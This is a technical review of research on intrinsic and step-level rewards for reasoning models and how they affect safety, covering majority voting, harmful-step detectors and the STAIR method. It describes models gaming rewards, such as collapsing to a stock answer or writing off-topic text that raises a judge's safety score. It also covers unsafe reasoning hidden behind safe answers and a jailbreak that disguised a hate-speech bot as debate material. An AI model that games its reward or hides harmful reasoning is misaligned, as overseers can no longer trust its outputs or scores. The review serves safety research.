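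Long training also tends to fail. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting, which at first matched training with correct answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

### Tokens, steps and whole responses

Several intrinsic rewards are easy to mistake for step-level rewards because they start from values for single tokens. The table shows what each one measures and what receives the score. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

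| Signal | What it measures | What receives the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-certainty | Distance from equal probabilities at each token | Whole response (average) |
| Token-level entropy | Entropy at each token, with low values preferred | Whole response (average) |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Log-probability of each token the model wrote | Whole response (average) |
| Probability disparity | Gap between the two likeliest tokens at each position | Whole response (average) |
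| Gradient norm | How strongly training on the response would push the model's weights | Whole response |
| Majority voting | Agreement between final answers | Whole response |

With any of these rewards, a confident but harmful step gets no separate score.

Two experiments come closer to scoring steps. SCOPE, the method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses the model's confidence in each step to weight the vote that selects the answer used as the label. Zuo and colleagues combined majority voting with PRIME, a training algorithm that works at the level of the reasoning process, and the combination's accuracy on MATH500 closely tracked GRPO's. Neither experiment includes a safety constraint. A model can also score its own steps when prompted, as in the STAIR method, and those scores can include safety.

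### When certainty rewards work for code

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested the first four signals in the table on programming. They left out majority voting because two correct programs can look quite different, which makes votes hard to count. Their main model, R1-Distill-1.5B, already wrote long reasoning traces. They trained it on 6,753 programming problems and compared the results with those from GRPO using a verifiable reward from test cases.

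The certainty rewards did well early on. Training on token-level entropy reached 16.6% accuracy on LiveCodeBench after 30 updates, while the test-case reward reached 15.4% after 100. By then, however, the certainty rewards had cut the average response from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 for the test-case reward. The self-certainty run fell to 9.3% accuracy by update 200. The other three certainty runs later produced responses of about 8,000 tokens, close to the maximum, with almost no variety.

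Jin and colleagues also checked whether certainty still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones. Training on self-certainty made the model more confident in both and left a smaller gap in confidence between them than training on test cases did. The reward became less informative as the model learned to maximize it. A penalty for drifting from the original model slowed the collapse in the self-certainty run but did not prevent it. Models with 4 and 7 billion parameters also wrote shorter and shorter responses.

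A short period of certainty training can still serve as a warm-up. After 50 updates on self-certainty, another 40 with test cases brought the model to 15.1%, about the same as using test cases throughout. After 105 updates on self-certainty, 40 with test cases brought it to only 12.0%. The warm-up reduces the need for test cases but doesn't raise the final score. Jin and colleagues recommend getting verifiable rewards where possible and otherwise limiting certainty rewards to early training.

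These results seem to conflict with Intuitor's gains on code, but that may be partly because of when training stopped. Zhao and colleagues trained on programming problems for 50 updates, about the point at which Jin and colleagues' self-certainty run peaked. Zhao and colleagues also started from base models that had not yet learned to write long traces, so there was less reasoning to lose.

### Mixing harmful prompts into mathematics

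Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured safety directly in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They applied majority voting to five small chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, using 83 problems from AMC, an American mathematics competition. A separate model judged whether responses to harmful prompts were harmful, but its judgments did not affect the reward.

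Training on mathematics alone usually had little effect on safety. Across five models and three collections of harmful prompts, the attack success rate changed by 6 percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 cases. In the other case, Llama-3B's rate on the WildJailbreak collection fell from 35% to 5%.

Khattar and colleagues then added about 50 harmful prompts from one collection at a time to the math problems. They extended training from 250 to 350 updates so the model would see as much mathematics as before. The table gives attack success rates before and after training, measured on other prompts from the same collection.

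| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

They conclude that training strengthens whichever behaviour is dominant. Models that mostly refused usually came to refuse more, while Qwen-1.5B became more compliant where it already mostly complied. The evidence is much weaker for compliance than for refusal, because only three cases started with an attack success rate above 50%. The rate rose by 12 points in one and hardly changed in another. In the third, Qwen-0.5B's rate fell from 74% to zero, contrary to the conclusion.

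The added prompts also reduced what the models learned about mathematics:

| Model | AMC accuracy before training | After mathematics alone | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama artifacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Llama-1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
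| Llama-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

Accuracy was lower than after training on mathematics alone in all 15 cases. Both Qwen models still improved on their starting scores, so the safety tax formula would give zero for them. Eight of the nine Llama results were below their starting scores, though some only slightly.

A possible explanation is that the models reused the same phrases on many different problems, which Khattar and colleagues found in the training logs. When the training data included WildJailbreak prompts, Llama-1B often wrote that a problem was a classic and the answer was 0. Its final score of 1.2% is equivalent to one problem in 83, about what a model might get by giving the same answer to every problem.

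### Why agreement wins, and why refusals agree more

Suppose the program samples eight responses to a harmful prompt. The prompt has no numerical answer, so the program uses the last token of each response as its "answer". The table shows the GRPO advantages for three possible groups of responses.

| Eight responses | Winning label | Advantage of each refusal | Advantage of each compliant response |
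| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 refusals with the same ending, 2 compliant | Refusal | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 6 compliant with the same ending, 2 refusals | Compliance | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 3 refusals with the same ending, 5 compliant with different endings | Refusal | +1.29 | −0.77 |

The first two rows show opposite effects of the same reward. Because the reward depends only on agreement, it strengthens compliance exactly as much as it would strengthen refusal.

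The third row illustrates Khattar and colleagues' explanation for why refusals gained more. Refusals tend to end in stock phrases, so their labels match, while harmful responses vary more and their votes split. In this row, most of the responses comply, but refusal still wins with three votes out of eight.

This could explain how Qwen-0.5B went from 74% to zero, since a quarter of the responses can win if the rest are scattered. It doesn't explain why Qwen-1.5B moved the other way on the same collection. Khattar and colleagues also tried giving every response without a number the same blank label. In some preliminary runs, this strengthened the shift towards refusal, though not for every model and collection. That fits their explanation only if compliant responses often contained numbers, for example in numbered instructions, and so did not share the blank label.

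Adding harmless prompts can also change safety. When Khattar and colleagues used 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts instead, the attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models. The largest increases were from 4% to 20% for Llama-3B and from 9% to 22% for Llama-1B. The researchers suggest that training made the models more compliant in general. Mathematics accuracy was again lower than after training on mathematics alone, by 0.4 to 14.6 points. The smaller differences may be noise, since they report 14.0% accuracy for Llama-8B after training on mathematics alone in one comparison and 11.0% in another.

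### Verifiable rewards and the independence condition

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study published by Amazon, asked the same question about verifiable rewards. Their theory treats a response as one of a fixed set of reasoning paths. Each path r has a probability g(r) of giving a correct answer and a probability s(r) of being safe. Training with a correctness reward and a drift penalty of weight β multiplies the probability of each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The resulting change in safety is

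change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are over the original model's paths. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the average level of safety does not change.

Suppose half of a model's paths succeed, and 80% of both the successful and the failed paths are safe. Training then leaves the share of safe responses at 80%. If instead 70% of the successful paths and 90% of the failed ones are safe, the share still starts at 80% but falls to about 75% after training with β = 1. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 or less in their runs. At values that small, the theoretical optimum would use almost only successful paths, and the share of safe responses would fall to 70%.

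The proof's conclusion therefore depends on whether independence holds, which the theory cannot settle. The proof also treats each prompt separately. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, so training on mathematics can change the response to a harmful request even if no harmful request appears in training. Khattar and colleagues' result with ordinary instructions is an example of this spillover, though with a different reward.

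Cho and colleagues' experiments show little overall change in safety after training with verifiable rewards. They tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training. With verifiable rewards for mathematics or code, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 points on average. In two models trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the share rose by 24.8 points. One of these was s1.1-32B, which *Safety Tax* had also found to be much less safe than the chat model it came from.

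The average combines decreases and increases. On 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, one training run cut a mathematics model's rate of harmful responses from 62.6% to 38.0%. But the rate for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the safest model before training, rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven. The supervised models gained 10 points or more on MATH500, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gained 0.6 points from the verifiable reward, so the supervised models had changed far more. Qwen2.5-7B is a better test because it gained 13.6 points on MATH500 from verifiable rewards. Its harmful rate on BeaverTails rose from 26.1% to 28.2%, which is a small enough difference that it could be due to chance.

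When training uses only mathematics, verifiable rewards and majority voting both change safety little on average. They differ when other prompts get into the training data. Cho and colleagues suggest giving zero reward outside the target task to keep safety and success independent. If every response to a harmful prompt earns zero, the rewards don't differ, so under GRPO the prompt has no effect on the model. Majority voting, by contrast, can pick a winner from any set of responses, so it can still reward some responses to a harmful prompt over others.

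Khattar and colleagues tried a similar rule with majority voting, giving no reward unless the winning label was a number. This removed both the shift in safety and the loss in mathematics for Qwen-0.5B with JailbreakV-28k prompts, but it failed against prompts designed to exploit the training method.

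## How well harmful reasoning steps can be identified

To penalize harmful steps, a training program needs a judge that can tell them from harmless ones. Steps are harder to judge than whole responses because a reasoning trace mixes plans, doubts, warnings and instructions, and the meaning of one sentence can depend on the next.

### Labelling the sentences of harmful traces

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 1,018 reasoning traces into 56,931 sentences and gives each sentence one of 16 labels. The traces come from four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the paper includes only those marked as harmful or partially harmful in an earlier dataset. The division into sentences is sometimes imprecise. In one worked example, a single "sentence" runs for several hundred words.

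The labels describe what a sentence does in the trace rather than its topic.

| Group | What the sentences do | Share of sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disabling safety | Override a refusal, recast the request as acceptable, or add a warning while complying | 2.9% |
| Enabling compliance | Assume the user means well, or adopt a persona without limits | 2.1% |
| Executing harm | Plan the task, supply harmful knowledge, check it, or work around obstacles | 60.5% |
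| Concealing harm | Explain how to avoid detection | 3.5% |
| Safety-preserving | Note a risk, cite a rule, or suggest a safe alternative | 8.5% |
| Neutral | Ask what the user wants, weigh the ethics without deciding, or fill space | 22.6% |

In 70% of the traces that reached harmful execution, the five sentences before it contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse for complying. A penalty on excuses alone would therefore miss the start of most harmful reasoning.

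Eight people, working in two groups, first labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces. Agreement within the groups was 0.74 and 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset, guided by 13 human-labelled examples. Kakkar and colleagues checked its labels by comparing how often each one appeared in the human and machine sets, and found similar proportions. This is a weak check, because two annotators can use a label the same number of times but apply it to different sentences.

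### How well detectors reproduce the labels

Kakkar and colleagues tested three kinds of detector: large models prompted with instructions and examples; small models fine-tuned on the dataset; and linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They scored each detector with macro F1. F1 combines precision (the share of a detector's flags that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and the macro version weights rare and common labels equally.

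| Detector | Macro F1 on 16 labels |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with examples | 0.41 |
| Linear probes, four models | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with examples | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.64 |

When the only labels were harmful and safe, the linear probes scored above 0.85. Two other activation-based methods scored between 0.70 and 0.80.

A penalty needs only this coarse distinction, so the higher scores are the relevant ones, but even they can allow many false flags. About 69% of the sentences in the dataset are harmful. If a detector has a macro F1 of 0.85 on this dataset and makes as many false flags as misses, it wrongly flags about a fifth of the harmless sentences. Harmless sentences inside harmful traces are probably unusually hard to recognize. The dataset has no harmless traces and no mathematics, so it doesn't measure the false-flag rate on ordinary reasoning.

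### When the safer label goes to the worse trace

Kakkar and colleagues also looked for cases where a single label for the whole response was misleading. They found seven prompts where one model's response was rated 1 (harmful) and another's was rated 0.5 (partially harmful). For two of the seven, the response rated safer had a larger share of harmful sentences. In one of these pairs, 62.5% of the sentences in the response rated safer were harmful, compared with 41.7% in the other.

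Seven pairs are too few to estimate how common this is, because the 95% confidence interval for two out of seven is about 4% to 71%. Both responses in each pair were unsafe. The share of harmful sentences also does not measure severity, and one sentence with a working recipe can be worse than ten sentences of vague planning.

Kakkar and colleagues describe the ratings as judgments of outputs, but the ratings appear to be the earlier dataset's labels for whole traces. They add up to 901.5 across the dataset, exactly the total for 785 harmful traces at 1 point and 233 partially harmful ones at 0.5. If so, the two cases show that two ways of grading a trace can disagree, which is a weaker finding than a safe answer hiding harmful reasoning.

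### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured that problem directly. They gave each of 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts, mostly from collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two judge models scored the reasoning trace and the answer separately, from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk), on twenty principles such as physical harm, privacy and legal compliance. A trace or answer counted as unsafe if its average score from the two judges reached 4 on any principle.

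A leak is an unsafe trace with a safe answer. In one leak, a user asked how to poison someone's food. In its trace, the model considered doses, ways to mask the taste and ways to avoid detection, and then it refused. An escape is a safe trace with an unsafe answer.

| Model | Leaks, share of all prompts | Escapes, share of all prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
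| R1-Distill-7B | 0.84% | 0.79% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Leaks occurred on less than 1% of prompts for 13 of the 15 models, and they outnumbered escapes in nine. The average severity score was higher for traces than for answers in every model, but by at most 0.03 points on the five-point scale.

These rates are low partly because most responses were safe throughout. A more useful figure for training is the share of unsafe traces that a check on the answer would miss. Li and colleagues do not report it, but they counted unsafe traces on 2,000 held-out prompts for three small models. Combining those counts with the leak rates suggests that between one in 20 and one in 15 unsafe traces ended in a safe answer. For these models, an answer check would catch most responses with unsafe reasoning, though it would not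 locate the harmful steps. *TRACE* (2026) also grades both stages in its dataset and reports 46% of traces and 45% of answers as unsafe. The number of leaks cannot be calculated from these totals, because escapes, where a safe trace ends in an unsafe answer, offset them.

Judge error could account for some of the leaks. If the judges wrongly marked 0.5% of safe traces as unsafe, that alone would produce a leak rate of up to 0.5%, higher than the rate for most of the models. On a validation sample of 80 traces and answers, the judges agreed with people about which traces were unsafe roughly as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.62), but people often disagreed about what counts as unsafe reasoning.

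The labels were still accurate enough to be useful. For each principle, Li and colleagues compared a model's activations in safe and unsafe cases, then shifted the activations towards the safe average when a new prompt looked unsafe. In R1-Distill-7B, this cut unsafe traces on the held-out prompts from 354 to 197 and lowered average accuracy on three general tests by 1.8 points. In MiMo-7B, unsafe traces fell from 237 to 54, but GSM8K accuracy dropped from 70.7% to 57.4%.

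One variant made R1-Distill-7B write repetitive or off-topic text, which raised the judge's safety scores because the text contained nothing harmful. A training reward based only on such scores would also be higher for this kind of text.

### Scoring coherence and safety separately

In *AURA*, Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model to give every step two labels, one for breaks in logic and one for safety. They focused on risks that depend on the situation, such as advising a user who is driving to answer a text message. A step can be logical and still dangerous, which a single score would hide.

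They generated 15,011 short traces of up to seven steps about such situations. GPT-4o labelled each step, and a second model checked the labels. About 30% of the steps had a coherence error and 45% a safety error. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, AffordRanker, to reproduce the labels. The table shows F1 scores on test steps with the natural mix of labels.

| Scorer | Coherence | Safety |
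| --- | --- | --- |
| Four process reward models not trained for safety | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Beaver-7B-v3.0-cost, trained on safety preferences | not applicable | 0.64 |
| AffordRanker | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The low safety scores in the first row suggest that a scorer trained to recognize good reasoning can't also judge safety. AffordRanker's lead is harder to interpret because its training data came from the same source as the test data. Adak and colleagues also discarded samples on which the second model disagreed with GPT-4o, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Their human validation covered whole responses, so it does not show how accurate the step labels are.

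AffordRanker's safety F1 was 0.94 on the first step and 0.93 on the last, but about 0.73 to 0.76 on steps two to four. It misjudged fewer than 12% of cases about ordinary goals but more than 28% of those about physical harm. It often missed dangers that the text only implied, such as hiking on an exposed ridge in a thunderstorm.

Adak and colleagues used the scorer to choose between finished responses, not to train the model that wrote them. In the full AURA method, the model criticizes two initial responses and writes eight new ones using that criticism, and the one with the best average step score is kept. A judge then counted how often the result was at least as safe as reference responses.

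| Method | Average safety rate, five models |
| --- | --- |
| No intervention | 22% |
| Step scorer alone | 26% |
| Self-criticism alone | 38% |
| Both, best of eight | 65% |

AURA's step scorer did little by itself but helped a great deal when combined with self-criticism. The published formula adds the two error labels and picks the highest total, which would select the worst response if taken literally, but the results suggest that the software reverses the sign. Averaging also lets good steps offset a dangerous one, so a single safety error in seven steps lowers the score by only one point out of 14. Although a judge scores each step, AURA therefore has no firm safety constraint. Its tests do not include mathematics or coding.

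### What false flags cost

Suppose a judge wrongly flags each harmless step with probability f, and its errors are independent. A solution with n harmless steps receives at least one false flag with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False-flag rate per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 33% |

If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, a 40-step mathematics solution has an 87% chance of at least one false flag and receives two on average. At 1%, the chance is 33%. Keeping the chance below 5% would require the judge to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless step in 800. The last column matters because reasoning models can write traces of several thousand tokens, which may contain hundreds of sentences.

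The effect on training depends on how the program uses the flags. Suppose it ranks safe responses first and treats any response with a flag as unsafe. A wrong 10-step guess would then rank above a correct 40-step solution, even if both were harmless, whenever the solution had a flag and the guess did not. This would happen 52% of the time with a false-flag rate of 5% per step, and 30% of the time with a rate of 1%. Training would unintentionally push the model towards short answers.

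A small fixed penalty does not necessarily solve the problem under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight correct solutions is falsely flagged, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.01. This matters most on problems the model already solves reliably, where the flag is the only difference in reward between the responses.

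Scoring individual steps limits the damage from a false flag only if the training program also assigns credit to individual steps. Even then, the damage can spread to other steps. In the step-level version of GRPO, for example, a false flag on step 30 also counts against the 29 correct steps before it.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, as AffordRanker's uneven errors show. Suppose the average false-flag rate is still 5%, but the judge wrongly flags half the steps in one problem out of ten and none in the rest. Only about 10% of the 40-step solutions then receive a false flag, instead of 87%, but each of those receives about 20 false flags.

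Clustered errors affect fewer solutions but can do more lasting harm. Random flags fall on different steps each time, so their effects tend to average out, apart from the bias against long solutions. A judge that reacts to words such as "poison" or "kill" makes the same mistake every time, for example on a toxicology calculation or a program that kills a frozen process. GRPO cancels the penalty if every response to a problem receives the same one, but if one method avoids those words, training favours it whether or not it is better.

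### Mentioning a harm and pursuing it

A model often has to name a harm in order to reject it. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to text classifiers, which can misclassify a reply as hate speech because it quotes the hateful claim it opposes. Similarly, a classifier of reasoning steps has to distinguish a model that is considering a harmful act from one that is working towards it.

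Kakkar and colleagues classify a sentence by its role in the trace. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as safety-preserving if a refusal follows, but as harmful if the model then complies. A judge can apply this rule during training because it has the complete response before it assigns rewards. But penalizing the warning could teach the model to omit it and comply anyway, so it would be better to penalize the sentences that supply the harmful material.

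Li and colleagues judge whether text is unsafe by how much it would help someone cause harm. On their scale for physical harm, a detailed description scores 3, below the threshold for unsafe, and step-by-step instructions score 4. Kakkar and colleagues, by contrast, tell their labelling model to treat a factual account of how a harm works as harmful knowledge. One of their examples is a sentence noting that brain surgery carries a risk of memory loss. That label makes sense in a trace about how to damage someone's memory, but the same sentence would be harmless in an answer to a medical student.

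Under either approach, the trace about poisoned food contains harmful steps even though it ends in a refusal, because anyone who reads it gets the details. A step that contains only "this could kill someone, so I should refuse" gives a reader nothing to misuse, and penalizing it would discourage the reasoning that leads to the refusal.

Some evidence links recognizing a problem during reasoning to safer answers. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divided reasoning traces from 19 models into short passages and labeled those that point out a legal or ethical problem separately from those with harmful content. GPT-4o's labels matched human ones 89% of the time. Models that more often worked out the user's intent before turning to a safe alternative tended to give less risky answers, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of this correlation probably follows from how the behavior is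 defined, because a model that turns to a safe alternative in its trace is likely to give a safe answer.

A judge can have a category between safe and unsafe for doubtful steps. *SFCoT* (2026) describes a system that rewords such a step several times and checks whether its safety score changes. This can expose a judgment that depends on phrasing, but it won't correct a judge that marks steps as unsafe because of their subject, such as toxicology, since rewording doesn't change the subject. Another option is to reward recognition of a harm. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with a sentence-level judge that looks for the first sign of safety awareness.

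## STAIR: step values from a model's own safety and helpfulness scores

A training program can put a value on a reasoning step by having the model finish the response many times from that point and averaging the scores of the final answers, without judging the step itself. *STAIR*, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first posted in February 2025, takes this approach with scores from the model being trained. It comes closer than any of the experiments above to combining an intrinsic reward, step-level values and an explicit safety constraint.

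STAIR trains a model to write out the risks of a request before answering, with the aim of replacing reflexive refusals. Chat models learn to open their reply to a harmful request with an apology, and a jailbreak (a prompt that disguises the request) can get them past those first words. In one example, a model refused to help automate hate speech on social media with a bot, but agreed when the prompt presented the bot as material for a debate class and told the model how to begin its reply.

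### Structured steps and the search tree

The first stage is a warm-up that uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model in a structured format. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, slightly fewer than 20,000 responses, about half to harmful prompts and half to ordinary ones. Each reasoning step is a marked block with its own title, and the final answer has a separate block, which gives the later stages clear boundaries between steps.

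The second stage is a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many continuations and keeps a running average of how well each one turns out. The prompt is the root of the tree and every reasoning step is a node. One pass works like this:

1. The program follows promising branches from the prompt to a step at the edge of the tree.
2. If it has visited that step before, the model writes four alternative next steps and the program picks one at random.
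3. The model continues from there to a final answer.
4. The model rates that answer for helpfulness and for safety, and a formula combines the two ratings into one reward.
5. The program adds the reward to the running average of every step on the path.

The search budget is 200 passes for each prompt. At each branch, the program chooses the step with the highest value of

v + 1.5 × √(ln N / n)

where v is the step's average reward so far, n is the number of visits to it and N is the number of visits to its parent. Suppose the parent has had 40 visits. A step with an average of 1.0 after 10 visits scores 1.91, while one with an average of 0.5 after only 2 visits scores 2.54, so the program tries the less explored step next. As the search goes on, good steps receive more visits than bad ones. An early step's value therefore leans towards its better continuations and overstates how the model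 would do without the search.

### How the model rates its own answers

The rating prompts, which Zhang and colleagues added in the July 2025 conference version, define the constraint. For helpfulness, the model grades its answer from 1 (everything wrong or irrelevant) to 5 (complete, with no errors). For safety, it labels the answer safe or unsafe. If the question has harmful intent, only a direct refusal counts as safe. If the intent is harmless, the answer must respect human ethics and contain no dangerous information. The program then rescales both ratings to run from −1 to 1.

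This makes the reward intrinsic, and unlike majority voting, it accounts for harm directly. The method still uses some outside help, though. GPT-4o wrote the warm-up examples, and for some questions with clear risks, Zhang and colleagues used a rule based on the response's length and whether it contains the word "sorry".

Rating only the answer also reduces the problem of false flags, because the model makes one safety judgment per response instead of one per step. If it wrongly marks a random 5% of the answers that follow a step as unsafe, the step's average score changes only slightly. But averaging does not correct a mistake the model repeats on every answer to a prompt.

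### Three requirements for the combined reward

Let H be the helpfulness rating and S the safety rating, with S positive for a safe answer and negative for an unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues require three things of the combined reward R:

- **Safety as priority.** Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one, however helpful either is.
- **Dual monotonicity of helpfulness.** Among safe answers, more helpful ones score higher. Among unsafe answers, more helpful ones score lower, because a better recipe for harm is worse.
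- **Degeneration to a single objective.** With safety held fixed at a suitable value, differences in R equal differences in H. With helpfulness held fixed at a suitable value, they equal differences in S.

The formula they chose is

R = S·H + 2S = S × (H + 2)

The factored form proves that safety takes priority. H lies between −1 and 1, so H + 2 lies between 1 and 3, and multiplying S by it keeps the sign of S. R is therefore positive for every safe answer and negative for every unsafe one, so a safe answer always scores higher than an unsafe one.

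The other requirements also follow. Increasing H changes R by S times the increase, so R rises for safe answers and falls for unsafe ones. If S is fixed at 1, then R = H + 2, so R depends only on helpfulness. If H is fixed at −1, then R = S.

| Final answer | H | S | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful and helpful | 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.32 |
| Harmful but of little use | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.20 |
| Refusal | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
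| Safe and helpful | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.52 |

Adding the ratings would not give the same protection. A helpful but mildly unsafe answer, with H = 0.9 and S = −0.3, has a sum of 0.6, which is higher than the refusal's 0.4. STAIR's formula gives the same answer −0.87, which is lower than the refusal's score.

In practice the ratings are coarser than in these examples. The safety label is either −1 or 1, and H has five grades, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Safe answers therefore score between 1 and 3 and unsafe ones between −3 and −1, so every safe answer scores at least 2 points higher than any unsafe one.

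### Where the formula comes from

Zhang and colleagues also prove which rewards can meet the second and third requirements. They assume that the effect of helpfulness on R depends only on how safe the answer is, so that ∂R/∂H = F(S) for some continuous function F. Integrating over H gives

R = F(S)·H + G(S)

where G depends on S alone. If differences in R must match differences in H when S is fixed at some constant C₁, then F(C₁) = 1. If they must match differences in S when H is fixed at C₂, then C₂·F(S) + G(S) has to equal S plus a constant c. Solving for G gives the full family:

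R = F(S)·H + S − C₂·F(S) + c

F must also be positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. Setting F(S) = S, C₁ = 1, C₂ = −1 and c = 0 gives STAIR's formula.

The theorem does not guarantee that safety comes first. With the same F but C₂ = 1, the reward becomes S·H, which belongs to the family but scores the refusal in the table at −0.45, below the useless harmful answer at +0.40. More generally, a reward of the form S × (H + k) ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one only if k is greater than 1, and STAIR uses k = 2.

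Zhang and colleagues compared four members of the family, each in one short round of training on 2,000 prompts. All four raised the safety score slightly, from 0.654 to between 0.663 and 0.675, and the differences between them were insignificant. They take this as a sign that the three requirements matter, rather than the exact formula. But every reward in the comparison met the second and third requirements, so the experiment can't show what happens without them. Each reward also has F(1) = 1, so with a two-way safety label all four assign the same difference between any two safe answers. They could differ only in how they treat answers that the model had marked unsafe.

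### What a step inherits from the final answers

Suppose the model tries two first steps in response to the disguised request for a hate-speech bot. One examines what the bot would be used for, and all four answers that follow it are refusals. If refusals get the lowest helpfulness grade, each scores 1, so the step's value is 1. The other step outlines the program. One of its four answers is a refusal scoring 1 and the other three are fully helpful code scoring −3 each, so its value is −2. Training will favour examining the bot's use over outlining the program, even though the outline may contain nothing harmful by itself.

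This distinguishes mentioning a harm from pursuing it. A step that names a danger keeps a high value if refusals follow, and no classifier has to recognize it as a warning. But STAIR rates only the final answer, so a trace that works out how to poison someone's food and then refuses scores as high as one that refuses at once. STAIR's constraint does not directly discourage harmful content in the reasoning, and none of the ten benchmarks in the study scores the reasoning separately from the answer.

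Averaging also weakens the priority of safety. The proof compares single answers, while training compares averages over many. Take an innocent question about cleaning an oven, where some helpful answers are safe and others recommend a dangerous mixture of chemicals. Suppose one step always leads to a safe but useless answer, worth 1. Another leads to fully helpful answers, of which a share p are unsafe, so its average is

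3 × (1 − p) − 3 × p = 3 − 6p

This is above 1 whenever p is less than one third, so a step that leads to a dangerous answer 30% of the time would outrank a step that never does.

The problem mostly disappears on plainly harmful requests, where the only safe answers are refusals. If every refusal earns 1 and compliance earns −3, the average is 1 − 4p, where p is the fraction of answers that comply, so any compliance lowers it. STAIR applies a strict ranking rule to final answers, but it applies something closer to a penalty to steps, and the strength of that penalty depends on how helpful the safe alternatives are. It sets no limit on how often violations may occur.

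### Preference training on pairs of steps

STAIR uses these values to build pairs of steps instead of feeding them into GRPO. It then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. Both steps in a pair follow the same prompt and earlier steps. STAIR keeps a pair only if the gap between the two values exceeds one threshold and the higher value exceeds another. The second threshold keeps a poor step from being preferred just because the other is worse.

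For a preferred step w and a rejected step l, the training loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a step, and π₀ is the probability under the model that generated the data. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in probability counts. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes the preferred step 50% more likely and the rejected step half as likely, the loss falls to 0.59 with β = 0.2.

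DPO changes the probabilities of the two competing steps in each pair and leaves out the steps they share. This is more precise than the step-level version of GRPO described earlier, in which a bad step also lowers the scores of correct steps before it. But DPO discards the size of the gap between the two steps, so once a pair has passed the thresholds, a disastrous step counts the same as a mildly inferior one.

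Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds, each with new search trees from the latest model. Every round used 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones, and the last two also included some jailbreak prompts. A small supervised term kept the model writing in the structured format.

### The process reward model at test time

The same trees supply data for a separate scorer. Zhang and colleagues took the model from the last round, replaced its output layer with one that produces a single score, and trained it on 70,000 pairs. Some pairs were complete responses. Others were partial responses with the same number of steps, which did not have to share any of those steps. The scorer r learns to make

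σ( r(a) − r(b) )

high when response a did better than response b in the search.

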